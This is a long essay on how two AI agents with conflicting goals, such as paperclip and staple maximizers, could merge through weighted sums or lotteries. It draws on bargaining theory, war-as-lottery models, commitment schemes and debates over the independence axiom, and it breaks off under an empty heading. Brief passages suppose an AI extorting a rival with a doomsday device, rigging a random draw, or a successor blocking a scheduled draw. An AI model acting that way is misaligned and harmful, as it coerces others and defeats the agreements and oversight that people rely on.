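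In Ngo's example of an outsider, one of Alice's allies sells pies to the merged successor more cheaply if Alice gets to eat them. He asks whether this would divert Bob's resources to Alice. It would if Alice and Bob have equal weights and costs are otherwise equal. Suppose a unit of resource buys 1 pie for either party, and the ally's discount raises this to 1.01 for Alice. If the two had stayed separate, with half a unit each, Alice would have got 0.505 pies and Bob 0.5. Because of this 1% difference, the merged successor instead spends the whole unit on Alice, who gets 1.01 pies while Bob gets none.

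If Alice and Bob are equally likely to have such allies, this is another uncertain cost, and both still expect to gain from letting the cake go where it is cheaper. If Bob knows that Alice has more friends, he can ask for a higher weight. With a weight of 0.55, he would lose the cake only if the discount raised Alice's output by more than about 22 percent. Otherwise he would get all of it, so Alice would have to consider how often that would happen before she agreed.

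What the parties know when they sign matters even more. If both already know that Bob needs less of the resource per cake, Alice will refuse the cost-based rule, because she would get nothing from it and could make 0.5 cakes with her own half. It is worse still if only Bob knows. In the example with outputs of 1.2 and 1, he will sign only when he is the one who needs less. If Alice offers the deal, she gets nothing half the time and makes 0.6 cakes with her own half the rest of the time, so she averages 0.30. She would average 0.55 without the offer, and she can work this out, so she won't make it.

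Economists have found the same pattern in bargaining generally. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on game theory, bargainers in simple models with complete information agree immediately and efficiently, while incomplete information is a leading explanation for delays and failures such as strikes, lawsuits and wars. Ngo's critic largely accepted this, and was much more sympathetic to objections based on imperfect information than to the cake example. The reader is therefore right about linear agents who start with equal power and sign before either learns the costs, provided the deal is carried out. But Ngo is also right that a deal both would accept under those conditions can fail when one agent knows more than the other.

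Neither of them considered how much risk the gain is worth. Suppose each party thinks the merger might fail and leave it with nothing, for example because of a lie or an outsider's discount. With outputs of 1.2 and 1, the deal is worth 0.60 if it succeeds and the even split is worth 0.55, so the deal is better only if the chance of failure is below 1 in 12. If the more efficient party can make twice as many cakes from the unit, each party expects 1 cake from a successful deal and 0.75 from the split, so the chance of failure can be as high as 25 percent. If that party can make only 1 percent more, the limit is about half a percent.

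## Drawing lots for the successor's goal

Agents who value cake linearly can divide it if they stay separate. But dividing the resources is useless in the example that turned Dai against his own proposal in 2008, so the two AIs in it need another way to share.

### Paperclips and staples

In Dai's example, one AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 percent of the reachable universe becomes its own item, and 0 otherwise. They can't both succeed, since that would take 120 percent of it. Both get 0 if they fight a ruinous war or convert half each, and an uneven split satisfies at most one of them. The only efficient outcomes they can bring about with certainty are therefore (1, 0) and (0, 1).

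Suppose the paperclip AI and the staple AI consider building a successor that gives their utilities equal weight. The successor would have a 95 percent chance of reaching the paperclip goal if it tried, or a 94 percent chance of reaching the staple goal. It would work only on paperclips, so the staple AI would refuse to merge. If the weight on staples were more than about 1.01 times the weight on paperclips, the successor would work only on staples, and the paperclip AI would refuse.

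Suppose the two AIs toss a fair coin that both trust, then build a successor that pursues only the winner's goal. Before the toss, the paperclip AI has a 47.5 percent chance of success and the staple AI has a 47 percent chance. One forum reader recalled thinking of this solution on first reading the example. In that reader's version, both AIs give up control of their resources before the toss, and the new AI is built only afterward.

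The order matters. If the AIs first built a successor with equal weights and asked it to toss the coin, it would have a reason to skip the toss, since making paperclips scores 0.95 and the toss averages 0.945. They could instead give it a utility function that depends on the coin, so that it wants paperclips after heads and staples after tails. But paperclips are slightly easier, so this successor would gain by making sure that the coin landed heads. The coin therefore has to land before the successor can interfere with it. (Whether two agents can rationally want a toss that their successor would rather skip is a separate dispute.)

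Dai wrote that each AI should agree to merge only if the merger gives it "close to 50%" probability of success. That is about right if the two are equally strong and one of them would probably win a war. In general, though, each AI will compare the merger with its chances in a fight. In a later forum version of the example, the threshold rises to 90 percent of the universe and each AI has a 30 percent chance of success if they fight, so there is a 40 percent chance that both fail. Either AI would then gain from any lottery that gave it more than a 30 percent chance of success.

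If neither AI knew which goal was easier, the equally weighted successor could replace a coin flip, as it can for linear agents who don't yet know whose cake will be easier to make. An actual coin flip works even when the parties know which is easier.

### A recipe for reaching the whole frontier

Forum writers extended the coin toss into a general three-step method for merging, which can reach any efficient point once lotteries are available. To see what each step adds, suppose the frontier is a straight line between (1, 3) and (3, 1), where the two utilities add up to 4, and curves away smoothly towards the axes at both ends.

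1. **Choose a weighted sum.** This is enough for any point that the sliding line touches on its own, such as a sharp corner or a point on one of the curved parts. The forum writers called these the "pointy" points.
2. **Add a rule for breaking ties.** With equal weights, every point on the straight stretch ties. With even a little more weight on A, the successor goes past (3, 1) and on to the curve. No weighted sum therefore selects (3, 1) alone, but the instruction "maximize the sum, and if options tie, take the one A likes best" does.
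3. **Draw lots between successors.** To reach (2, 2), the parties toss a fair coin between a successor that breaks ties in A's favor and one that breaks them in B's favor. If the first has a 3/4 chance instead, the expected utilities are (2.5, 1.5).

Another forum writer questioned the second step, since any point on a flat face of a polyhedron is a mixture of its corners, and weighted sums can already select corners. The recipe's inventor replied that he was thinking of a frontier like the one above, where the flat part runs smoothly into a curve and has no corner at its end. They agreed that the step hardly matters if there are finitely many outcomes. The step is also useful when B's weight is zero, because breaking ties in B's favor prevents the waste that can otherwise occur.

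A successor with a tie-break is not quite an expected utility maximizer. If it breaks ties in A's favor, it ranks (3, 1) above (1, 3), and (1, 3) above (0, 0). The von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions require some lottery between (3, 1) and (0, 0) to be exactly as good as (1, 3). No such lottery exists, because any chance of (0, 0) brings the expected sum below 4.

The recipe sometimes leads to a lottery between a compromise and one party's goal, rather than between the parties' original goals. Suppose the possible outcomes give A and B utilities of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6), and A is strong enough to insist on an expected utility of 7. If the parties draw lots between their original goals, A needs a 70 percent chance of winning, and B expects only 3. If they instead draw between a successor with equal weights, which would choose (6, 6), and one that serves A alone, they can give the compromise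 a 75 percent chance. A still expects 7, but B now expects 4.5. The parties should therefore look for good compromises first and use the lottery only to move between neighboring corners of the frontier.

The parties bargain over a probability distribution over weights, then draw the successor's weights from it. If the bargain they want is at a sharp corner of the frontier, they put all the probability on one set of weights and need no lottery. If it lies on a straight stretch, the probabilities determine what each party can expect.

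Probabilities are also much easier to bargain over than weights when the frontier is straight. Moving a probability from 0.49 to 0.51 transfers an expected 2% of the prize, whereas the same change in a weight can transfer all of it. Small errors in estimating waste also matter less. If delivering the cake to Bob unexpectedly wastes a crumb, a lottery between his goal and Alice's still gives him the agreed chance of getting the cake, minus that crumb.

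### Why bargaining solutions assume a convex set

The recipe doesn't specify which probabilities the parties should choose. Economists call a rule for this a bargaining solution. It selects an outcome based on the feasible set and the disagreement point. The best-known rule maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. Nash derived it from a few conditions. One is that the parties don't settle for a deal if another would be better for both. Another is that they gain equally if their situation is symmetrical. A third, known as independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that if they would choose a deal from a set, they would also choose it from any subset that contains it.

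Nash's proof depends on convexity. He sets the zero of each scale at the disagreement point and chooses the units so that the deal with the largest product of utilities is (1, 1). Suppose the utilities of some feasible deal added up to more than 2. Then a small step from (1, 1) towards that deal would raise the product above 1. Because the set is convex, that step is feasible, which contradicts the assumption that (1, 1) has the largest product, so no deal can add up to more than 2. The whole set then fits inside a symmetrical square whose edge passes through (1, 1). The solution for the square is (1, 1) by symmetry, and by independence it is also the solution for the original set.

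Convexity also guarantees a single answer. Suppose two parties get nothing without a deal and can choose only (4, 1) or (1, 4). Both products are 4, so the rule gives a tie. If they toss a fair coin, each party's expected utility is 2.5, and the product is 6.25. Xu and Yoshihara (2004), in *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems*, extend Nash's solution to nonconvex sets and accept that it can return several outcomes. They note that such sets can arise when people don't maximize expected utility, in which case the utility of a coin toss needn't equal the average utility of its two results.

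Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms also leads to a unique solution. Their rule gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. It still gives a single answer on a non-convex set, but that answer can be inefficient. If the parties can choose (4, 1), (1, 4) or anything worse, each could gain at most 4, so the rule selects the best deal that gives both the same amount. That deal is (1, 1), even though (4, 1) is better for A and no worse for B. Xu and Yoshihara therefore drop full efficiency and require only that no deal be better for both parties at once. If the parties can flip a coin between (4, 1) and (1, 4), the rule gives each an expected 2.5, which is efficient.

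Dai's example is worse than either of these cases because, without a lottery, no outcome makes both AIs better off than a fight that each has some chance of winning. Nash excluded such problems, and Xu and Yoshihara also require at least one outcome from which everyone gains. Adding the coin flip makes Dai's example a bargaining problem in their sense.

The two solutions can disagree even on a convex set. Suppose A and B get nothing without a deal and can draw lots over a prize worth 1 to each. Both rules then give each party a half. Now suppose that B's goal can never have more than a 50 percent chance. Nash's rule still gives each party a half, because that deal remains available. The other rule gives A 2/3 and B 1/3, because A could get at most 1 and B at most 0.5. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) argues that Nash's condition keeps a solution from reflecting changes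 in bargaining power when the feasible set shrinks.

### War as a costly lottery

To compute the odds, the parties need to know what each would get without a deal. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives a simple model from political science. It treats war as a costly lottery, which each side wins with some probability and both sides pay to fight. In his example, two people must divide $100, and either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any division that gives each more than $30.

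That argument works for money but not for Dai's AIs, because any division of the universe leaves at least one of them with nothing. Fearon accepted that an indivisible prize might explain a war between rational states, but he thought such prizes were rare. He also pointed out that the parties could take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did to allocate construction contracts among their families.

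Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, went further and argued that an indivisible prize never explains a war by itself. A war gives each side some chance of getting the prize, but both suffer losses in fighting it. Both would prefer a lottery with the same chances, which would avoid those losses. The argument holds even for parties that like risk. According to Powell, they may still fight because they may be unable to bind themselves to the lottery's result.

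Suppose the paperclip AI, A, would win a war against the staple AI, B, with probability 0.6. Suppose also that, whoever wins, there is a 20 percent chance that the war leaves the universe too damaged for either goal. Then A's chance of success in a war is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and B's is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the disagreement point is (0.48, 0.32). (It matters that the damage is a matter of chance. A war that always destroyed exactly 20 percent of the universe would leave the winner with 80 percent, which is more than it needs, so fighting would cost these two AIs nothing on average.)

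If they merge peacefully and the successor is certain to reach whichever goal it receives, a lottery that gives A's goal probability *q* is worth *q* to A and 1 − *q* to B. A accepts if *q* is at least 0.48. B accepts if 1 − *q* is at least 0.32, which means that *q* is at most 0.68. Nash's solution maximizes

(*q* − 0.48) × (0.68 − *q*),

which is largest halfway between the two limits, at *q* = 0.58. Each AI then gains 0.10 over its chances in a war. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is also 0.58, because each party could gain at most 0.20 and so gets half of that.

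Powell's lottery, which copies the odds of the war, would set *q* at 0.60. Both AIs would accept this too, but A would gain 0.12 and B only 0.08. The difference grows as war becomes more destructive. If A would still win 60 percent of the time, the numbers are:

| Chance that war ruins the prize | Value of war to A and B | Probabilities both accept for A | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.57, 0.38 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.595 |
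| 20% | 0.48, 0.32 | 0.48 to 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.30 to 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 90% | 0.06, 0.04 | 0.06 to 0.96 | 0.51 |

If war would do almost no damage, the lottery's odds have to be close to each side's odds of winning the war, and A would refuse a fair coin. A's military advantage matters little if war would ruin almost everything, and Nash's solution is then close to a fair coin.

The result changes only slightly if one goal is harder to reach. Suppose a peaceful successor would succeed 95 percent of the time with paperclips and 90 percent of the time with staples, while the value of war stays at (0.48, 0.32). The probability of drawing paperclips in Nash's solution then falls from 0.58 to about 0.575. A successor that gave the two utility functions equal weight would make only paperclips.

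These calculations assume that the AIs agree about the war. In Fearon's example, if both people are certain of winning, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy them. A lottery can fail in the same way. Suppose A and B both put the chance of ruin at 20 percent. If each believes it would win 60 percent of the time, each demands at least a 0.48 chance in the lottery, which leaves a narrow range of acceptable odds. If each believes it would win 70 percent of the time, each demands at least 0.56, and no lottery can give both of them that much. Fearon argues that fully rational parties with the same information would not disagree in this way, but they may have private information and reasons to misrepresent it.

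A party can also try to improve its odds by making disagreement worse for the other side. Suppose A builds a device that would wreck the universe if A lost the war. A's chance in a war is still 0.48, but B's falls to 0, so A's chance under Nash's solution rises from 0.58 to 0.74. A gets this increase without having to use the device. The forum writer who set out the three-step recipe considered the line between bargaining and extortion the hardest part of the problem. The recipe doesn't settle where that line is, because it works for any odds the parties agree on, including odds that one of them extorted.

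### Distrust of the random device

A lottery helps only if both parties trust its odds. Each might suspect the other of rigging it, especially when the whole universe is at stake and both are skilled at deception. They can fight a war without this trust, because each side controls its own forces.

Both parties can accept the draw even if they somewhat distrust each other. If A has a 0.58 chance of winning an honest draw but thinks there is a chance *r* that B has rigged it and will certainly win, A expects 0.58 × (1 − *r*). This is better than war as long as *r* is below about 17 percent. B, which expects 0.42 from an honest draw, can tolerate a chance of up to about 24 percent that A has rigged it. The parties can adjust the odds to reassure whichever is more suspicious. But if each assigns the same probability to cheating by the other, acceptable odds exist only when that probability is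 no higher than the chance that war would ruin the prize. At 20 percent each, the only acceptable odds for A are 0.60, and if both suspicions are any higher, they will fight. Two AIs that could fight almost without loss would therefore have to trust the device almost completely to accept a draw.

The two AIs can draw lots without relying on each other's honesty. Each secretly picks a whole number from 0 to 99 and seals it, for example with a cryptographic commitment, which hides the number and prevents anyone from changing it later. They then open both numbers, add them and keep the last two digits. If the result is below 58, A's goal wins. For instance, 37 and 85 add up to 122, which gives 22, so A wins. Every result from 0 to 99 is equally likely as long as one of the AIs picks its number at random and keeps it secret until both are opened, so each AI can guarantee fair odds whatever the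 other does.

The draw is most vulnerable when the AIs open their numbers. Whichever AI opens last learns the result first, and if it has lost, it may claim that something went wrong. The parties can agree that anyone who fails to open its number loses, but somebody has to enforce that rule. A party that has kept its weapons can refuse to accept a loss, which is a good reason to hand over the resources before the draw, as the forum reader suggested.

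The AIs must trust the process that builds their successor anyway, so they could have the same jointly monitored process read the two numbers and add them, with little extra to check. They have to check before the draw, because they can infer almost nothing about cheating from a single result. A party with a 58 percent chance of winning will lose an honest draw 42 percent of the time. The Mafia families could watch many lotteries over the years and object if one family kept winning, but the two AIs draw only once.

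## Whether a merged agent can rationally prefer a lottery

The paperclip AI and the staple AI would both accept a fair coin toss to decide their successor's goal, but a successor that maximizes expected utility would never prefer a coin toss to both of its outcomes, because its utility for the toss is the average of its utilities for the outcomes. This is a puzzle if the two AIs already count as one agent while they negotiate, because that agent seems to have exactly this preference. Either the preference can be rational, or the two AIs are not yet one agent when they toss the coin.

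### The independence axiom

Under the independence condition, mixing the same chance of a third option into two others must not change how they rank. This rules out preferring a lottery to all of its prizes. Suppose an agent is indifferent between paperclips and staples. Mixing each option with an even chance of paperclips leaves the first as certain paperclips and turns the second into a fair toss between paperclips and staples. Independence requires the agent to be indifferent between these two as well, so it cannot prefer the toss. If the agent instead prefers paperclips to staples, by the same reasoning it must prefer certain paperclips to the toss.

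People break this rule when they gamble with money. In an example from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), someone prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into both. This person wants to avoid the risk of getting nothing, whereas the case for a merged agent that prefers lotteries rests on fairness between the parties it acts for.

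### Diamond's objection

Harsanyi's theorem, which makes a group's utility a weighted sum of its members' utilities, assumes that the group's preferences satisfy independence. Peter Diamond objected to this assumption in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967). *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) adapts his example to two people and two policies. The first policy is worth 1 to the first person and 0 to the second, and the second policy is worth 0 to the first person and 1 to the second. An equally weighted sum gives the same value to the first policy as to a fair coin toss between the two. Diamond argued that the group should prefer the coin toss because it is fairer.

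In a familiar version, a parent with one treat and two children would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. *Fairness risk preferences and independence impossibility theorems* generalizes such cases and shows that even very weak requirements of fairness in people's chances conflict with independence.

The argument sets four claims against each other:

1. It is equally good for the group if A gets the treat or B does.
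2. A fair toss is better for the group than giving the treat to either of them outright.
3. If B ends up with the treat, the outcome is the same whether or not there was a toss.
4. The group's preferences satisfy independence.

Independence forbids a merged agent from preferring a coin toss to both of its possible results, if each result is the same whether it is chosen directly or reached by the toss. This holds whether the results are equally good or one is slightly better. Defenders of Harsanyi deny that the toss is better, Diamond gave up independence, and some writers deny that a result reached by the toss is the same as one chosen directly.

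The parties' own preferences don't establish that the toss is better. A would rather have the treat outright than toss for it, and so would B, so neither policy is worse than the toss for both. In a merger, the parties have an additional reason to toss a coin, because each can refuse the deal and fight, but it doesn't follow that a merged agent would value the toss.

Whether the coin toss is fair depends partly on when fairness is judged. Judged ex ante, by expected utilities before the coin lands, the toss gives each person 0.5. Judged ex post, by the outcome, one person has 1 and the other has 0, just as they would without a toss. Mongin and Pivato (2018) similarly distinguish two versions of the Pareto principle, depending on whether society respects people's unanimous preferences before or after uncertainty is resolved. They explain that society can adopt both resulting criteria under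 risk, where the probabilities are given, but not under uncertainty in general. Diamond's toss involves only risk, so the disagreement about it concerns fairness rather than the odds.

### Atlanta, Boston or California

The AI researcher Scott Garrabrant also rejected the independence axiom in 2022, in his theory of geometric rationality. His example is a married couple choosing where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so if these were the only options, they would move to Boston. But Bob has an 80 percent chance of a job offer in California, which he would like far more than either city and Alice would like about as much as Boston. They agree to go to California if the offer comes. If it doesn't, they will go to Atlanta, because the chance of California already gives Bob such good prospects.

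The couple therefore prefer Boston to Atlanta but reverse that preference when each comes with the same 80 percent chance of California, which violates the independence axiom.

Garrabrant's rule for such choices is to calculate each party's expected utility for a plan, then take the geometric mean of the results. For two parties with equal weights, this is the square root of the product, so the rule ranks plans in the same order as Nash's solution if failing to reach a deal is worth 0 to each party. Suppose Atlanta, Boston and California are worth 3, 2 and 2 to Alice, and 1, 4 and 10 to Bob.

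| Plan | Alice expects | Bob expects | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.2 | 10.4 | 18.04 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.8 | 10.8 | 17.60 |

The sum favors Boston over Atlanta in both comparisons, while the product favors Boston in one and Atlanta in the other.

A gambler who takes the geometric mean over the possible results of a bet, to make a bankroll grow as fast as possible, maximizes the expected logarithm of money, which satisfies independence. Garrabrant's rule instead averages each person's utility over chance first and then multiplies across people, so it can strictly prefer a lottery to every prize in it. If the paperclip goal has probability *q* of winning the draw, the product is proportional to *q*(1 − *q*), which is largest at a half. A successor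 that followed this rule would therefore choose to toss a fair coin between paperclips and staples.

### Paying for a plan they already had

The standard objection is that a couple like this will pay for things they could have had for free. Suppose the job offer falls through, and someone offers to let them switch from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. If they now compare only the two cities, Boston is better, so they pay. They could have planned on Boston from the start and kept the penny.

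Garrabrant answers that they would turn down the exchange. Bob got an 80 percent chance of California in return for agreeing to go to Atlanta otherwise. An agent is called updateless if it sticks to the plan it judged best before learning the outcome.

Gustafsson describes a money pump that also works on agents who foresee its later steps. In the couple's case, the exploiter would approach them before they hear about the job and let them pay to keep their Atlanta plan. If they refuse and the job offer falls through, the exploiter will let them exchange it for the Boston plan for free. They foresee that they would accept, so refusing to pay means ending up with the Boston plan, whose product is 17.60. If paying lowers each person's utility by 0.01, the Atlanta plan still has a product of 2.19 × 8.19, or about 17.94, so they pay. But they could have kept the Atlanta plan for free by refusing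 both of the exploiter's offers.

This argument assumes that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still bring about. An updateless couple reject that assumption, and Gustafsson argues that they have no good way to do so. If they go to Atlanta while preferring Boston, they are choosing against their own preference. If they change their preferences to fit the plan, that suggests the original ones were flawed. They might make themselves unable to deviate, but the original problem didn't include that option, and somebody could charge for it. With the numbers above, the couple would give up to about 0.04 units each to be bound to the Atlanta plan. If binding required more than that, they would decline it and face the original problem again.

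Gustafsson's objections are strong against one person who no longer sees any point in an old plan. But the couple's plan still has a point for Alice, who agreed to California on the understanding that she would otherwise get Atlanta. It is also less far-fetched that a machine would be unable to deviate if two parties designed and inspected it together. He is right that binding the machine takes resources, but the parties to a merger have to spend resources on building and checking it anyway.

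Updateless agents also have to decide how far back to look. Suppose Alice once had an excellent chance of getting a wonderful job in Denver, but lost it before Bob applied for his job. If the couple counts from before that disappointment, Bob has the claim to compensation, and they should perhaps go to Boston. The example doesn't establish which date is right. For a merged successor, the date of the merger is a natural choice, because both parties consented then, based on what they could expect at the time.

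### Putting the chance into the outcome

One of Garrabrant's readers thought the couple needn't violate independence. They could have an ordinary utility function that depends on whether Bob had a chance at the job. The couple could then treat "Atlanta, after Bob missed out on California" and "Atlanta, when California was never possible" as different outcomes, and rank them differently relative to Boston. The parent with the treat can likewise count "B wins a fair toss" as a better outcome than "B is simply given the treat". This reply keeps independence and denies the third claim in Diamond's argument.

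The redescribed outcome has to include how likely the offer was, as well as the fact that no offer came. With the numbers above, if the couple compare only the two plans, they prefer to fall back on Atlanta when the chance of California is more than 5/9, and on Boston when it is less. Expected utility theory normally leaves an agent's beliefs and its way of deciding out of the description of outcomes, because if any feature of the decision may count as part of the outcome, every pattern of choice fits some utility function and independence no longer rules anything out.

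Gustafsson responds by limiting what an agent can rationally care about. He argues that adopting a plan gives an agent no reason to stick to it, and that a lost opportunity is a sunk cost. That seems right about plans but less clearly right about fairness, since someone who asks whether both children had a chance at the treat isn't making an obvious mistake.

The redescription doesn't fit the paperclip and staple AIs, however, because neither cares whether its items came from a fair toss. A successor that did care would have a goal that neither original AI had, and it might sacrifice some of what both wanted for a fair procedure.

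### Whether a couple has preferences

Another reader objected to calling any of this a preference, because a rule for joint decisions can be a sensible compromise without being what anybody wants. When the job falls through, Bob would still be happier in Boston, but he goes to Atlanta because he made a promise and doesn't want to upset Alice. On this view, independence applies to Alice and to Bob, but not to "the couple", which is just the name of an arrangement between them. This view also holds that Harsanyi's weighted sum is the only group rule that behaves like a preference.

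Garrabrant asked in reply whether Bob himself has preferences and, if so, why the couple can't have them too. He thinks one person's competing desires need the same kind of fairness as two spouses do.

Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey study what a group does instead of what it prefers. They adapt the Pareto principle to choices and prove that a planner who respects it has to randomize. Their rule amounts to random dictatorship, in which a draw selects one member and the group does what that member would choose. The members' weights are their chances of being selected. In Diamond's example, each policy then has an even chance. Nobody has to compare one person's utility with another's.

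Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey also describe three people whose majority votes form a cycle, in which *x* beats *y*, *y* beats *z* and *z* beats *x*. Their utilities almost cancel out, but a weighted sum chooses *z* every time because of a tiny imbalance, just as it gives Alice all the cake when her weight is 0.51. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey consider this unfair and would draw lots among the three favorites.

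Random dictatorship makes a poor merger deal when there is a good compromise, though, because it only ever draws between the parties' favorite outcomes.

### When Bob can pay Alice

The couple's plan is also wasteful if Bob can compensate Alice. When the offer falls through, moving to Boston instead of Atlanta gains Bob 3 and costs Alice 1. Suppose he can transfer utility to her one for one, perhaps by doing more of the housework. If they go to Boston and he transfers 2, Alice ends up with 4 and Bob with 2, instead of the 3 and 1 they would have had in Atlanta. Including the chance of California, Alice's expected utility rises from 2.2 to 2.4, and Bob's from 8.2 to 8.4.

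Garrabrant agrees that if Alice and Bob can transfer any amount of utility at a fixed rate, they should maximize the sum of their utilities at that rate and then compensate each other. He chose a big, lifelong decision for his example because Bob might have no way to compensate Alice for it.

If either the paperclip AI or the staple AI wins, it can't compensate the loser, because a smaller share of the universe is worth nothing to the loser. A lottery takes the place of compensation by giving each party a chance at a prize they can't divide. When one partner can easily compensate the other, the couple loses this reason to violate independence.

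### Two ways to build fairness into the successor

If the parties want fairness, they might try to give the successor a goal that includes it. The result depends on whether the successor applies fairness to outcomes or to expectations.

Suppose the merged agent maximizes the expected value of the smaller of the two realized utilities. It can choose a certain (4, 4) or a fair coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10). One party always gets 0 from the toss, so the toss scores 0 and the agent chooses the compromise, which scores 4. Yet both parties prefer the toss, which gives each an expected utility of 5. The agent satisfies independence, since it maximizes the expected value of a number attached to each outcome, but it fails by overruling both of the parties it was built for. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* gives the same warning about adding a term for equality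 to an AI's utility function.

A milder version adds the square roots of the two utilities, so a gain counts for more when it goes to the party with less. The compromise then scores 4 and the toss about 3.2. If the compromise were worth *x* to each party, this successor would choose it over the toss whenever *x* was above 2.5, even though both parties prefer the toss when *x* is below 5. Raising the utilities to the power 0.9 narrows the range of mistakes to between about 4.6 and 5. The same thing can happen when only one party is affected. If A can have 1 for certain or an even chance of 0.5 or 1.6, A prefers the gamble, which averages 1.05, but the square-root successor takes the certain 1.

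Now suppose the successor applies the fair rule to expected utilities, maximizing the smaller one. The toss scores 5 and the compromise 4, so it tosses the coin, as both parties want. But if A wins, carrying out the result gives B nothing and scores 0, while another toss scores 5. The successor therefore tosses again, and does so after every result. If each toss uses up 1 percent of the remaining prize, about 63 percent is gone after a hundred tosses. The successor can't value the even chance once it has seen the coin, because that chance no longer exists for it. One of Garrabrant's readers made the underlying point that probabilities describe what an agent doesn't know.

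Limiting the successor to one toss doesn't help if (4, 4) remains available. Once the coin lands, the successor prefers the compromise to giving one party nothing, so it abandons the result. Both parties end up with 4 whether or not it tosses, instead of the 5 they could each have expected. Multiplying the expected utilities, as Garrabrant does, causes the same problem, since 10 × 0 is less than 4 × 4.

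An updateless successor avoids this by continuing to judge plans by what each party could expect on the date of the merger. It tosses the coin once and carries out the result. After the toss, however, its fairness no longer affects what it does, and it acts exactly like a successor that had only the winner's goal from the start.

A weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities also produces the couple's plan. If Alice's weight is 4 and Bob's is 1, Atlanta scores 13, Boston 12 and California 18. A successor with these weights goes to California if it can and otherwise to Atlanta, and any weight on Alice between three and nine times Bob's gives the same plan. The successor would also choose Atlanta over Boston if California had never been possible, so it satisfies independence. The possibility of California affects which weights Alice and Bob would agree to, but they agree on the weights before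 the successor exists.

### Leaving the lottery in the deal

The simplest way to resolve the puzzle is to make the lottery part of the deal and build the successor afterward. During the toss, the paperclip AI and the staple AI are still separate agents with separate goals. Each would rather win outright than toss a coin, so neither prefers the lottery to both of its prizes. Each can accept the lottery as better than a war without violating independence. The successor they build after the toss is an ordinary maximizer with no reason to want another lottery.

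Dai therefore went too far when he concluded that two rational agents might have to merge into an irrational one. They can merge into a rational agent as long as they sign before they know which rational agent it will be.

This works only if the parties finish drawing lots before the successor takes control. Suppose they schedule a second draw for a thousand years later, to give the loser another chance. A successor that wants paperclips would expect to make fewer of them if staples won that draw, so it would have a reason to prevent or rig it. To enforce the draw, the parties would need to leave some power outside the successor, which would make the merger incomplete.

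For the same reason, the successor won't correct an unfairness that nobody foresaw. If it maximizes only the winner's goal, it will ignore any compromise it discovers that would give the loser almost everything the loser wanted and leave the winner only slightly worse off. The parties can reduce this risk by holding the lottery between weighted sums that each give both sides some weight.

Moving the lottery into the deal also doesn't answer Diamond's objection, which was about what a society should prefer. Someone who believes that people are owed a fair chance can still say that Harsanyi's sum leaves out something morally important, even if two AIs would find the deal useful. And the solution isn't available to one person with conflicting desires, the case Garrabrant cares about most, because the desires were never separate agents who could sign a contract, and the losing desire is still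 there after the toss.

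## Splitting a resource or drawing lots: linear, concave and convex valuations

The paperclip AI and the staple AI need a lottery because half of the universe is worth nothing to either of them. Few goals are like this, and if half of a resource is worth something to both parties, they can split it instead. Whether a split or a lottery is better depends on how each party's utility grows with its share.

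### Half for certain, or a coin toss for everything

Suppose two agents bargain over one unit of a resource, and an agent that receives a share *r* has utility *r*<sup>*a*</sup>. Getting nothing is then worth 0 and the whole unit is worth 1, whatever the exponent *a* is. If *a* is below 1, the utility is concave, so each extra bit of the resource adds less than the one before. If *a* is 1, it is linear. If *a* is above 1, it is convex, so each extra bit adds more.

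The exponent affects the value of an even split but not the value of a fair coin toss for the whole resource, which is worth 0.50 to each agent.

| Exponent | Even split | Coin toss for everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (concave) | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 1 (linear) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 (convex) | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The table follows from Jensen's inequality. If a utility curve is concave, a straight line joining two of its points never rises above it. At the midpoint, the line's height is the average utility of the two outcomes, and the curve's height is the utility of the average amount. An agent with concave utility therefore likes getting the average amount for certain at least as much as a lottery with that average. An agent with convex utility has the opposite preference, and one with linear utility is indifferent.

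The rule also covers uneven odds. Suppose two concave agents are planning a lottery over several possible divisions. The two shares add up to the whole resource in every possible result, so their averages do too. The agents can therefore each take their average share instead of holding the lottery, and neither will be worse off. Two convex agents can replace a division with a lottery. An agent with a share *q* would rather have a chance *q* of getting everything, and a single draw can give one agent the chance *q* and the other 1 − *q*.

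Economists use the same family of curves to measure attitudes to risk, and call it constant relative risk aversion. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) uses it this way, with concave utility representing risk aversion, linear utility risk neutrality and convex utility risk seeking. "Relative" means that the size of the resource makes no difference. For example, an agent with square-root utility is indifferent between a 50% chance of getting the whole resource and a guaranteed quarter of it.

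An agent with linear utility is by definition indifferent between half a cake and an even chance of the whole cake, because preferences over lotteries define the utility scale. An agent who prefers the half has a concave utility function. Linear agents can therefore choose between splitting and drawing lots on practical grounds. Splitting is more practical because it needs no trusted random device and leaves no loser who might back out.

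An expected utility maximizer never prefers a lottery to all of its prizes. This holds even for convex agents, which one of Ngo's readers thought were a counterexample. An agent whose utility is the square of its money prefers an even chance of two dollars or nothing, with an expected utility of 2, to the average of those prizes, a certain dollar with a utility of 1. But as Ngo replied, it would rather have the two dollars outright, so it satisfies independence.

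### How concave utility turns weights into shares

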